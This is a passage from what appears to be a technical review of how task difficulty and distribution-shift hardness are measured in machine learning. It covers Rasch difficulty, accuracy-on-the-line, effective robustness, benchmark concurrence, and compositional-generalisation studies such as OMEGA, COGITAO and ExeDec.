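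The mean score was 0.36 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, where the networks reached 83% accuracy. On three shifted sets, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10.1 (71% accuracy), 0.54 for CIFAR-10.2 (69%) and 0.64 for CINIC-10 (57%). The score was highest for CINIC-10, which was also the hardest set by accuracy, but it put the other two in the wrong order, though they are very close. Şimşek and colleagues say that the score depends on the model and the training data as well as the image.

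### Item response theory with thousands of language models

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to six sets of questions, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. It estimated each question's difficulty together with each language model's ability, using public leaderboard answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per set.

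To check the result, they sorted each set into ten groups of increasing difficulty and tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been in the pool. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This is good evidence that a broad ranking can carry over to new models, but weaker evidence for the ranking of questions of similar difficulty, because each group averages over many questions. The pool is also less varied than its size suggests, because many models on the leaderboard were fine-tuned from the same few base models.

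The estimates differed a lot from common guesses about what makes a question hard. The number of solution steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K, but −0.08 in MATH. School grade was also a poor guide. Anyone who ranks tasks by step count should first check it against models' answers to the same kind of question.

Kordi and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one difficulty group at a time. The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning problems, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. In the Rasch model, a rise in ability improves the chance of success on every item, so a single ability can't describe this change. One difficulty scale may still be a reasonable summary of how existing models differ, but learning doesn't necessarily move a model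 along that scale.

The published difficulties can't be used to rank whole tasks either. Kordi and colleagues estimated them separately for each dataset, so a difficulty of 1 in GSM8K need not equal a difficulty of 1 in MATH. Putting different benchmarks on one scale requires models tested on several of them, which is how Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks. Measuring how much harder a distribution shift makes a task would require estimating the difficulties of the familiar and shifted items together, then comparing them.

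### Demand scales

Zhou and colleagues avoid pooling by rating each question on their 18 scales. They wrote a rubric for each scale, with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level, and GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with levels that five people had agreed on. *Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

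A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions whose demands on every other scale are no higher than that level. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the questions in that comparison right. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a pooled estimate, its ability also wouldn't change if the study included more models.

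Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models to predict its success on individual questions. Each predictor's inputs were the 18 demand levels and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned Llama that read the questions directly did as well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new tasks (0.79).

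These results suggest that the scales measure real properties of the questions. But the demand levels don't produce a single ranking. If one question is rated 4 for logic and 1 for history, and another is rated 1 for logic and 4 for history, neither is harder for every model. The predictor ranks such questions differently for each model, and building one for a new model requires that model's answers to many rated questions.

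The scales are also a poor measure of distribution shift, because a question's ratings don't depend on a particular training set. Naming a red square would receive the same ratings whether or not the training pictures included red squares. One scale, atypicality, rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in sources such as websites and textbooks, but this rating is based on text in general rather than on what a particular model was trained on.

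### Accuracy on the line

When many models are given the same familiar test and the same shifted test, their accuracy on one often closely predicts their accuracy on the other. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's familiar accuracy against its shifted accuracy. On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line. The R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on later satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

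The lines are straightest on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds but uses the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers an explanation that is close to the Rasch model. Let Φ be the function that turns a probit value back into a probability. Suppose a model of skill s has a chance Φ(s − d) of success on an image of difficulty d, and a test's difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its accuracy is then

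Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test is a straight-line function of s, so accuracy on one test is also a straight-line function of accuracy on another. If the shifted test has the same σ and a mean difficulty higher by 1, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. With σ = 1, accuracy falls from 50% to 24% for a model of skill 0 and from 98% to 92% for a model of skill 3.

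This suggests comparing shifts by their lines instead of their gaps. The lines give a consistent ranking if they don't cross, but they can cross if the shifts change the spread of difficulties. Suppose two shifts start from the same familiar test, and x is a model's probit accuracy on that test. The first shift changes x to x − 0.5, and the second changes it to 1.5x − 0.5. A model with 84% familiar accuracy then scores 69% under the first shift and 84% under the second, while a model with 16% scores 7% and 2%. The first shift is harder for the strong model and the second is harder for the weak one, even though both lines fit every model exactly.

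*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) addresses why such different models share a line. It proves that their accuracies must lie close to a line if the shift is not too large and stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. In pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and usually on fewer than 5%. This is another form of the agreement on single items that Bogin and colleagues found in language models.

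Without this agreement, even a moderate shift can change how models rank. Mania and Sra describe three imaginary models that make errors independently and score 60%, 70% and 80%. They then change how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs, by no more than they had measured between ImageNet and a newer version of its test set. The scores become 65%, 57% and 83%, so the first model now ranks above the second.

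### Models above the line

Once a line exists, it can show whether a model copes with a shift better than its general ability would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness. If acc₁ is a model's familiar accuracy, acc₂ its shifted accuracy, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a familiar accuracy of x, then

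ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but it also started higher. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 67% for the first model and 78% for the second, ρ is +8 points for the first and −2 for the second.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods meant to increase robustness left models close to the line on natural shifts. Among accurate models, the main exceptions were some trained on much more data, which were only 1 or 2 points above the line. One model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. For shifts like these, a ranking based on ordinary models would have applied quite well to most of the others.

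Selecting test items with one model can make the relation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the new one nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these pictures, while the scores of stronger models rose steeply with their ImageNet accuracy. The test's apparent difficulty therefore depends a lot on whether a model is weaker or stronger than the one used to select the pictures.

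For other shifts, no line usefully relates familiar accuracy to shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on tissue images from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% familiar accuracy had shifted accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Wenzel and colleagues found clear lines for DomainNet but not for several other tasks. On SVIRO, which uses simulated pictures of car interiors, networks had nearly the same familiar accuracy but very different shifted accuracies. On Terra Incognita, all the networks did badly after some shifts, and after others the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

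Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on shifted data fall systematically as accuracy on familiar data rose, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can. Wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit those labels, can make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

Checking for a line normally requires correct labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree also follow a line. Researchers can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data.

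### When a pooled ranking carries over

A large difference between tasks is more likely to hold for other models than a small one. Every architecture in the study by Wenzel and colleagues lost at least 49 points on Terra Incognita and at most 6 on iWildCam, so no choice among those architectures would reverse the order. Both tasks test models on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but iWildCam's training photographs come from many locations and Terra Incognita's from one, which probably explains much of the difference. PACS and DomainNet were so close that their order depended on the scale and on the number of transformers.

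The new model also needs to have learned in a similar way to the models in the pool. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a pool of only one kind would have given misleading predictions for the other. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, both kinds followed the same line, so researchers have to check each shift separately.

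Results from a pool of models can be uninformative about a much stronger model, even one of the same kind. If no model in the pool solves either of two items, we can tell that both are hard but not which is harder. Any difference between their estimated difficulties then comes from the assumptions of the statistical method. Similarly, if every model in the pool scores near zero on a task, the models have almost no accuracy left to lose, so the gap measured on them is little help in predicting how much a much better model would lose.

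One way to test a pooled ranking is to leave out a whole family of models, estimate task difficulties from the rest, and check whether those estimates order the tasks correctly for the omitted family. Leaving out models at random is a weaker test, because other models from the same families remain in the pool. The Qwen3 test was only a partial version of the family test, because the leaderboard already included earlier Qwen models. If the estimates order the tasks incorrectly for the omitted family, the ranking describes only the models used to produce it.

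## How difficulty measures have been tested

Leaving out a family of models tests whether a pooled ranking carries over to new models. A measure computed from the data has to show more than that, because a formula can fit the splits its designers had in mind and fail on others. A good measure should pass four tests:

1. It predicts accuracy on splits that nobody used to devise it.
2. It does so for architectures that nobody used to devise it.
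3. It predicts better than simple rivals, such as the length of the examples or the amount of training data.
4. When researchers change its value and hold everything else fixed, accuracy changes too.

*ODP-Bench* evaluates predictions about models that are already trained, and accepts either an estimate close to the true accuracy or a score that correlates with it. Most difficulty measures are designed only to correlate with accuracy. But a measure can do that without capturing what makes a split hard. If the splits with the most new combinations also have the longest test sentences, a count of new combinations will predict accuracy even if only length affects it. The best protection against this is to change one property of the splits while holding the others fixed.

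Pruthi and colleagues took the sequences of random letter tables, on which models that gave the final answer directly had scored 0%, and padded them with an operation that does nothing. With this padding, "A, nothing, B" in training computes the same function as "nothing, A, B" in the test. Accuracy became nearly perfect on test sequences with the same number of real operations as the training sequences. When the number differed, the padding didn't create these matches, and the models failed completely.

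### Whether benchmarks agree about models

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) examined whether the same models do best on different benchmarks for compositional generalisation. It used four datasets. SCAN and COGS were generated from rules, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and in Spider, which covers many databases.

They split these datasets in eight ways: at random, by length, by template, by high compound divergence, by a version of compound divergence for human-written data, by isolating "jump" in SCAN, by isolating "turn left" in SCAN, and by using the special test set of COGS. Not every method suits every dataset, so this produced 18 splits.

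The team trained two LSTMs and a Transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained models T5 and BART, and added Neural-BTG, a network designed for compositional tasks. All six are small by current standards, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

The concurrence of two splits is the Kendall correlation between the models' scores on them. Six models make 15 pairs. If two splits put 12 pairs in the same order and 3 in opposite orders, their concurrence is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

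Concurrence between pairs of splits averaged only 0.22. Random variation explains some of this, since retraining the same models on the same split with different random seeds gave an average of 0.76. Sun and colleagues therefore set the threshold for high concurrence at 0.7, and only 10 of the 153 pairs passed it. Some of these 10 combined a random split with a compositional one. For example, the random split of GeoQuery and the template split of Spider had a concurrence of 0.84, which may reflect general skill at turning questions into queries more than skill at recombination.

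Pairs of splits made from the same dataset by different methods had an average concurrence of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for pairs made from different datasets by the same method. Model rankings were therefore more similar between splits that shared a dataset than between splits that shared a definition of compositionality. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because fewer than 20 pairs share a method but not a dataset. Sun and colleagues found clearer evidence when they created a length split for COGS, so that all four datasets had one. The concurrence between these length splits averaged 0.16.

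Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed with each other more (0.54) than splits of the rule-generated datasets did (0.22). Agreement was lowest between splits of human-written and rule-generated datasets, at 0.19.

The choice of words also affected the results. When the team replaced words in COGS with made-up strings, T5's accuracy on the compositional test fell from 83% to about 50%, below the small Transformer, which stayed at about 57%. T5 still scored almost 100% on ordinary test sentences. Giving each word its own new name doesn't change the counts of primitives and combinations, so neither compound divergence nor any other measure based only on those counts could have predicted T5's fall.

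### Ranking models and ranking tasks

Concurrence shows whether tasks rank models alike. A difficulty measure needs models to rank tasks alike, which is a different property:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Task B | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Task C | 95% | 75% | 55% |

Tasks A and B have a concurrence of −1, yet B is harder than A for all three models. Tasks A and C have a concurrence of 1, but A is harder for model 1 and C is harder for the other two.

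The same thing happens with the real scores. The length splits of SCAN and GeoQuery have a concurrence of −0.09, but all six models did worse on the SCAN split. Across the 14 non-random splits, the Kendall correlation between two models' orderings of the tasks averages about 0.55, calculated from the published mean scores. The ordering of tasks is thus considerably more consistent across models than the ordering of models is across tasks. T5 is the main exception, largely because it scored 95% on the SCAN split that isolates "jump", while no other model scored above 0.4%.

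Some of this agreement comes from the datasets rather than the shifts, since every model did worse on Spider than on GeoQuery even with random splits. Within GeoQuery, all six models found the template split easiest of the three shifted splits, then the one with high compound divergence, then the length split. Within Spider, length was the hardest of the three for T5 and BART but the easiest for the other four models.

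On Spider, the template split was harder than the compound-divergence split for all six models, but on GeoQuery the order was reversed. Knowing which method produced each split therefore isn't enough to rank two splits by difficulty, even when the models agree.

In the simplest case where one difficulty ranking of tasks holds for every model, each model has a single ability and each task consists of equally hard items that fit the Rasch model. Every task would then rank the models in the same order, apart from chance, so low concurrence between tasks rules this case out.

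In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) object that Sun and colleagues didn't account for general ability, since a better model tends to do better on every test. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 training examples. During each run, they tested the model repeatedly on familiar data and on seven shifted test sets.

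They then fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on a shifted set from accuracy on familiar data. If the curve predicts 60% and the model scores 65%, the remainder is 5 points. This remainder resembles effective robustness, except that the curve is fitted to one model at different stages of training. The correlation between the remainders on two shifted sets shows whether the model does unexpectedly well on both at the same stages.

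No consistent pattern emerged. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models weren't more consistent. The published accuracies also show that which of two tasks is harder can depend on the model. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 75% on SciTail, a set based on science questions, and 49% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. The largest OLMo2 model scored 54% on SciTail and 67% on PAWS. Guessing would score 50% on either, so each model had learned almost nothing that helped on the set where the other did better.

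### Distance to the nearest puzzle

A task may be hard if it is far from anything in training. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, using a vision network trained from scratch and the ARC puzzles introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

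The network represents each puzzle's rule as a list of 512 numbers. For each test puzzle, the team adjusted only these numbers and froze the rest of the network, so the training and test puzzles were in the same space. They then found the training puzzle nearest to each test puzzle.

On the closest tenth of the test puzzles, the network's result often matched its result on the nearest training puzzle. It also failed many of the most distant ones. But for most puzzles, distance usually did not reliably predict success, and standard alternatives such as trained classifiers did no better. The paper gives no figures for this result.

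This distance depends on the network's representation, so it isn't a data-only measure. That dependence should help the distance predict the network's failures, but it may also explain why the distance didn't predict them. If the network hasn't learned a rule, the numbers it assigns to that rule may mean little, and so may any distance computed from them.

Counting related training examples worked much better on a simpler dataset. Each puzzle moves one coloured cell up to five squares horizontally and up to five vertically, which makes 121 possible rules. For the rule "three right, two up", the measure is the number of training rules that move three right or the number that move two up, whichever is smaller. Success rose sharply once this number reached 2, which is also the number of training combinations per value that Uselis and colleagues needed for their proof about additive representations.

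The arrangement of the training rules mattered more than a small difference in their number. When trained on 30 rules chosen at random, the network struggled with test rules that shared a movement with only one training rule. It solved almost all the remaining rules when trained on 33 rules arranged so that each horizontal and each vertical movement occurred three times. The count of training rules that share a movement with the test rule has been tried only on this network and this very simple task, not on other architectures or the real ARC puzzles.

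### A held-out test that looked easier

Researchers sometimes check a difficulty measure against misleading accuracies. In *PĀŅINI*, Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) developed rules for building robot actions and robot bodies. They trained a transformer on 600 action sequences, such as approaching, grasping and lifting a block, and tested it on sequences with the steps in new orders. Its error was 0.044 on familiar orders and 0.012 on new ones, so the shift seemed to make the task easier.

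The same happened in all five repetitions with different random seeds. Sequence length did not explain the difference, which was even larger among sequences of equal length. Debnath and Roy Choudhury traced it to a single step, rotating a tool around a randomly chosen axis, which appeared in one of the three training templates and none of the held-out ones. Error was 0.181 on sequences with a rotation and 0.001 on those without.

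The sequences without a rotation are the better comparison. Their error of 0.001 appears to come from familiar orders alone. The error on new orders was about 12 times as high, so the new orders were probably harder after all. In the part of the study about robot bodies, which didn't have this problem, error rose from 0.0002 to 0.043 on bodies with more legs and segments than those in training.

A measure that correctly rated the new orders as harder would have seemed to fail here. Debnath and Roy Choudhury note that putting some rotations in the held-out set would have prevented this.

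### Pair coverage or variety

Henry (2026), in *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows*, first tested pair coverage, the share of the pairs of primitives in the test set that also occur in training. Henry fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, on COGS training sets of 4,000 examples. The measure seemed to work at first, as accuracy was 34.1% with high pair coverage and 7.9% with low coverage.

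But the high-coverage sets had about 4,000 different examples, while the low-coverage sets had 200 examples repeated 20 times. Henry therefore ran the comparison again in two ways:

| | High coverage | Low coverage | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 different examples against 200 | 34.1% | 7.9% | +26.2 points |
| 200 different examples in each | 3.9% | 7.9% | −4.0 points |
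| 200 in each, all chosen at random | – | – | +0.4 points |

In the second comparison, an algorithm chose the high-coverage examples to include as many pairs as possible, and it tended to pick unusual sentences. For the third, Henry drew many random sets and kept those with the highest and lowest coverage, provided that their sentences were about as complex and long as usual. Coverage no longer had an effect when these sets were compared.

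Henry divides the original difference into 30.2 points from the variety of examples, −4.3 from unusual sentences and 0.4 from coverage. Each figure is the change from one comparison to the next, so the three must add up to the original difference, and their exact sum is not extra evidence for this division.

A later experiment is more convincing, because accuracy in the third comparison was low whatever the coverage. With 1,000 or 2,000 different examples, raising coverage by 10 to 12 points changed accuracy by less than half a point. Repeating examples did not make up for a lack of variety either. With 4,000 different examples, showing each one 64 times as often changed accuracy by less than a point.

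Coverage may still matter, because the experiments compared sets whose coverage differed by at most 15 points once Henry had controlled for the other causes. In a companion post of the same title (2026), Henry adds that deliberately including rare pairs might still help. Uselis and colleagues found in their vision experiments that covering more combinations changed what networks learned, and Wang and colleagues' robot did much better when its 16 training instructions covered every pair. But Henry's result shows why a comparison of training sets has to hold the number of different examples fixed.

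Henry also tried to rank four datasets by how much a small transformer trained from scratch gained from more varied examples. A "pair" was something different in each dataset. In COGS, for example, it was a noun and its role, while in CFQ it was two symbols in the same database query. To put the datasets on one scale, Henry sorted examples into types by number of parts, number of pairs, depth and output length, and counted the types.

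The order of the datasets depended on where the boundaries between types were drawn, and it stayed the same under only 15 of 44 ways of drawing them. Under all 44, accuracy did not improve on CFQ but did on the other three datasets. With five random seeds per setting, no two datasets differed significantly.

Starting accuracy also affected the comparison. Henry divided each gain by the room left for improvement, so a 3-point gain counts as 3.3% when accuracy starts at 10% and as 6% when it starts at 50%. The largest result was 2.41 times the smallest. If all the datasets had gained 3 points, the ratio would still have been 1.66. Henry divided 1.66 by 2.41 and attributed about 69% of the spread to starting accuracy. But a ratio of 1 means no spread, so the share is closer to 0.66/1.41, or 47%.

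### The measures against the four tests

The table rates each measure on the four tests. "Partly" means the result is mixed or covers only a narrow range of cases, and a dash means the studies behind the measure don't settle whether it passes.

| | New splits or items | New architectures | Simple rivals | Controlled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | – | – | – | – |
| Chollet's generalisation difficulty | – | – | – | – |
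| Inductive bias complexity | – | Partly | – | – |
| Compound divergence | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Similarity index (c) | Partly | Partly | – | Yes |
| Shared equivalent sequences | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| Position-wise coverage | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| Pair coverage | Partly | – | No | Partly |
| Bound for robot instructions | No | – | No | – |
| Easiness from local structures | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
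| Shared contexts (k) | Partly | – | – | – |
| Interference score | Partly | – | – | – |
| Confusion score | Partly | – | – | – |
| Average gap over many models | – | Partly | – | – |
| Rasch difficulty | – | Partly | – | – |
| Demand scales | Yes | – | Partly | – |

Easiness has the best record, although all the models in its tests were Transformers or included one.

Compound divergence has the most evidence from different architectures, but the results of controlled changes are mixed. On CFQ, accuracy fell as divergence rose. When Moisio and colleagues added to the SCAN training data, both accuracy and divergence rose.

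Pruthi and colleagues have strong evidence from controlled changes, but nearly all of it comes from transformers. When they tested ordinary computer programs, they kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and replaced function names with random strings, so neither the amount of data nor the names explain the improvement. They note that they couldn't control the length or structure of these programs in the same way.

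The compositionality gap can't pass the first test as it stands, because calculating it requires a model's answers to the composed questions. One could instead check whether a gap measured on some questions predicts failures on others, or whether several models' gaps rank tasks in the same order as a new architecture's gaps do. Chollet's ratio can't be tested in its exact form, because no program can compute it.

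Researchers could easily run the first test on inductive bias complexity by scoring several shifted splits of one dataset with Boopathy and colleagues' formula and training models on those splits.

Comparing all the measures on the same splits would be more informative still. Bogin and colleagues did this for easiness and compound divergence, but the similarity index, position-wise coverage and pair counts come from separate experiments on different data. Researchers could calculate every measure for one set of splits, publish the predicted order of difficulty, and only then train architectures that were not used to devise any of the measures. They would need more than the usual five random seeds per setting, because differences between similar splits could otherwise easily be due to chance.

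## Which kinds of shift are hardest

Several studies have tested the same learner on more than one axis of shift, so we can compare how hard the axes are within each study. Scores from different studies can't be compared this way because they also reflect differences in the model, the training and the task.

### More complexity, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of shift in mathematics: more complex versions of the training problems, problems that combine two skills the model had practised separately, and problems that look familiar but need a new strategy. In one example of the third kind, the model practises finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) by elimination, a long step-by-step method. The test then asks for the rank of a large matrix with a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number,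 and 0 elsewhere. This matrix has only two different rows, so anyone who notices the pattern can see that its rank is 2 without using elimination.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. For each setting, the team trained it on 1,000 problems from the two lowest complexity levels, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

This training helped on problems one level more complex, though by very different amounts. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 30% to 91% at the familiar levels and to 83% at level 3. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the familiar levels and 8 points at level 3. Problems that combined two skills usually improved by less than 6 points. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy often stayed at 0%. In the matrix example it fell from 70% to 40%, perhaps because training had made the model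 more likely to use elimination.

New strategies were therefore the hardest axis, and extra complexity was the easiest, but only when complexity increased by one level. When finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the model scored 3% at level 5, the same as before training, and including levels 3 and 4 in the training made no difference.

The axes also overlap, because the axis a problem falls on depends on what the training set contained. The paper uses one problem, counting the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon, to illustrate two axes. If a model was trained on octagons, this is a more complex problem. If it was trained to rotate polygons and to find patterns in strings of letters, the problem requires it to combine those skills.

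The model trained on polygons and letter patterns improved from 5% to 20% accuracy on problems meant to combine the two skills. But it scored only 16% on the letter patterns alone, so the combined problems either didn't need that skill or needed an easier form of it. A low score on such problems is therefore weak evidence of a failure to combine skills.

Sun, Hu and colleagues also varied the training while keeping two sets of combined problems fixed. On one set, which combined matrix rank with probabilities of arrangements, accuracy was 30% before training. It rose to 38% after training on both skills, but fell to 12% after training on linear equations and common divisors instead. With 20 to 50 test problems per setting, the 8-point rise is at most four problems, so only the fall is large enough to take seriously.

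### Why accuracy falls on longer problems

A common explanation for failure on longer problems is that small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without error only 36% of the time, even if every step is familiar.

Sun, Hu and colleagues found evidence that this was only part of the problem. They tested four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, whose accuracy fell from near 100% on simple problems to about zero on the most complex ones. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about matrix rank, calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at level 1 but under 40% at level 7, while the share made up of guesses about the answer grew. The calculations it did make were more often correct at the higher levels. The model had apparently stopped working through the problem, which would lower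 accuracy even without arithmetic errors.

Extra attempts brought accuracy close to 100% on simpler problems about distributing letters among boxes, but at level 6, none of up to 32 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32, so the chance of success on each level 6 attempt must have been far below 5%. The models had enough room to write out a systematic solution, which the team estimated would take about 21,000 tokens.

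Checking can also do harm. In about 38% of the wrong answers at level 1, a model had found the right answer and then rejected it. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but these results show that a low score on longer problems can have several causes.

### Changes to coloured grids

Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) compared more axes of shift on simpler material in *COGITAO*. Each model receives a grid with a few coloured objects and must produce the grid that results from applying operations such as rotation, mirroring or translation to each object. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. The team trained four networks from scratch, each with about 1 million parameters, on 100,000 examples per experiment.

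In the experiments on composition, each model learned three operations, and a code told it which to apply and in what order. Training included single operations and sequences of two. The test for new combinations used a two-step sequence that training had left out, and the test for depth used three-step sequences. In the other experiments, each model learned one operation and then had to apply it to grids of an unfamiliar kind. The table gives accuracy on familiar and then on shifted data:

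| | Plain transformer | Grid transformer | Looped transformer | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 objects instead of 1–2 | 98% → 79% | 99% → 90% | 94% → 86% | 100% → 90% |
| Larger grids | 82% → 2% | 98% → 77% | 93% → 55% | 99% → 62% |
| Larger objects | 58% → 23% | 85% → 27% | 92% → 27% | 82% → 27% |
| Asymmetric, multicoloured objects | 46% → 22% | 87% → 19% | 87% → 38% | 81% → 32% |
| Greater depth | 29% → 4% | 63% → 8% | 82% → 7% | 84% → 8% |
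| New combinations | 17% → 0% | 60% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 45% → 0% |

By shifted accuracy, new combinations were the hardest shift for all four networks and extra objects the easiest. Ranking the shifts by points lost would give a different order. The grid transformer lost 68 points on the more complicated objects and 60 on new combinations, but the 60-point loss took its accuracy to zero.

Comparing composition with the other axes is not entirely fair, because learning one operation is easier than having to read a code and apply several operations. This helps explain why familiar accuracy was lower in the composition experiments. It can't explain the whole difference between the axes, since the looped transformer had 81% familiar accuracy on composition and still got almost none of the new combinations right.

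Larger grids were the second-easiest shift for three of the networks, but about as hard as greater depth for the plain transformer. The likely reason is that the networks represent position differently. The plain transformer learns a separate vector for each cell. During training, the cells beyond the edge of a normal grid contained only padding, so it never learned to draw an object there. The other three use rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two cells the same way anywhere on the grid. The grid and looped transformers differ from the plain one in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

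### The same shifts on larger models

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave similar tasks to large pretrained models, with five worked examples in each prompt. When the prompt named the operations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems with familiar combinations. It solved 34 with larger grids, 33 with more objects, 24 with greater depth and 14 with new combinations. This order is close to that of the small networks, although the models differ greatly in size and training. OpenAI's o3 also did worse with greater depth and new combinations than with larger grids or more objects. However, it solved 43 of 100 problems with larger grids and 28 of 100 with more objects, whereas every small network did better with more objects than with larger grids.

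The result for depth is odd, because a three-step sequence should be at least as hard as a two-step one for a model that carries out one step at a time. One explanation is that the two tests used different sequences. The test for new combinations used one particular pair of operations in each experiment, such as doubling an object and then cropping its outline, and some of these pairs may be difficult. The test for depth used every three-step sequence. If a sequence can repeat an operation, some three-step sequences are also composition equivalent, in Pruthi and colleagues' term, to familiar ones. For example, mirroring an object twice and then moving it up is the same as moving it up.

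A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the choice of operations matters. The grid transformer trained on sequences made only of movements, which are easy to learn, with ten times as much data as in the main experiments. Across four settings of dataset size and training time, its accuracy was between 30% and 51% on new combinations and between 8% and 30% on greater depth. New combinations were easier than greater depth in three of the four settings, and the fourth was almost a tie. With a mixture of moving, rotating and mirroring, the order reversed, and the same network again got about 0% on new combinations and 1% to 6% on greater depth.

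A shift can also look harder because the prompt leaves out evidence. In some tests the examples contained only two-step sequences, so the model never saw an operation by itself. When the prompt named the operations, this made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of 50 new combinations, down from 14. When the prompt used codes such as "t1", it solved 4 of 49, down from 18 of 50. The model can understand "rotate" without an example, but it has to work out what "t1" means from the grids.

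### Five ways to change a program

Computer programs make it possible to vary several axes with the same basic operations. Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *ExeDec*, defined five splits and applied them to DeepCoder, a simple language in which each line applies one operation to a list of integers. The learner sees inputs and outputs and has to find a program that connects them. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, used the same splits:

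| Split | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 4 lines | 5 lines |
| Mixed concepts | Operations from only one of two groups | Operations from both groups |
| Reversed order | One group always before the other | The opposite order |
| New operation | Scanl1 alone, or other operations without it | Scanl1 together with other operations |
| New use of an operation | Scanl1 with subtraction or minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication or maximum |

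Scanl1 applies a function cumulatively along a list, so with addition it turns [1, 2, 3] into [1, 3, 6].

Macfarlane and colleagues trained two kinds of small network from scratch on about 11.6 million tasks. Their new design, the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), represents a program as a sequence of symbols and executes them one at a time. The other, a Latent Program Network (LPN), represents the whole program in one step. NLI did better on longer programs and mixed concepts, while LPN did better on reversed order and new uses of an operation. A design that can run for more steps has an obvious advantage on longer programs, so each kind of shift seems to test a somewhat different ability.

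This doesn't necessarily mean that the two networks rank the axes differently, since the same axis could still be harder for both.

Shi and colleagues describe a different way of making unfamiliar programs easier. Their method, ExeDec, uses one network to predict the result of the next line and another to write a line that produces it. It then runs that line and repeats the process with the updated data. If the first line of a five-line program is right, the remaining problem needs only four lines, as in training. With transformers trained from scratch, ExeDec was two to four times as accurate as an ordinary transformer on the shifted splits, but only slightly better on familiar programs.

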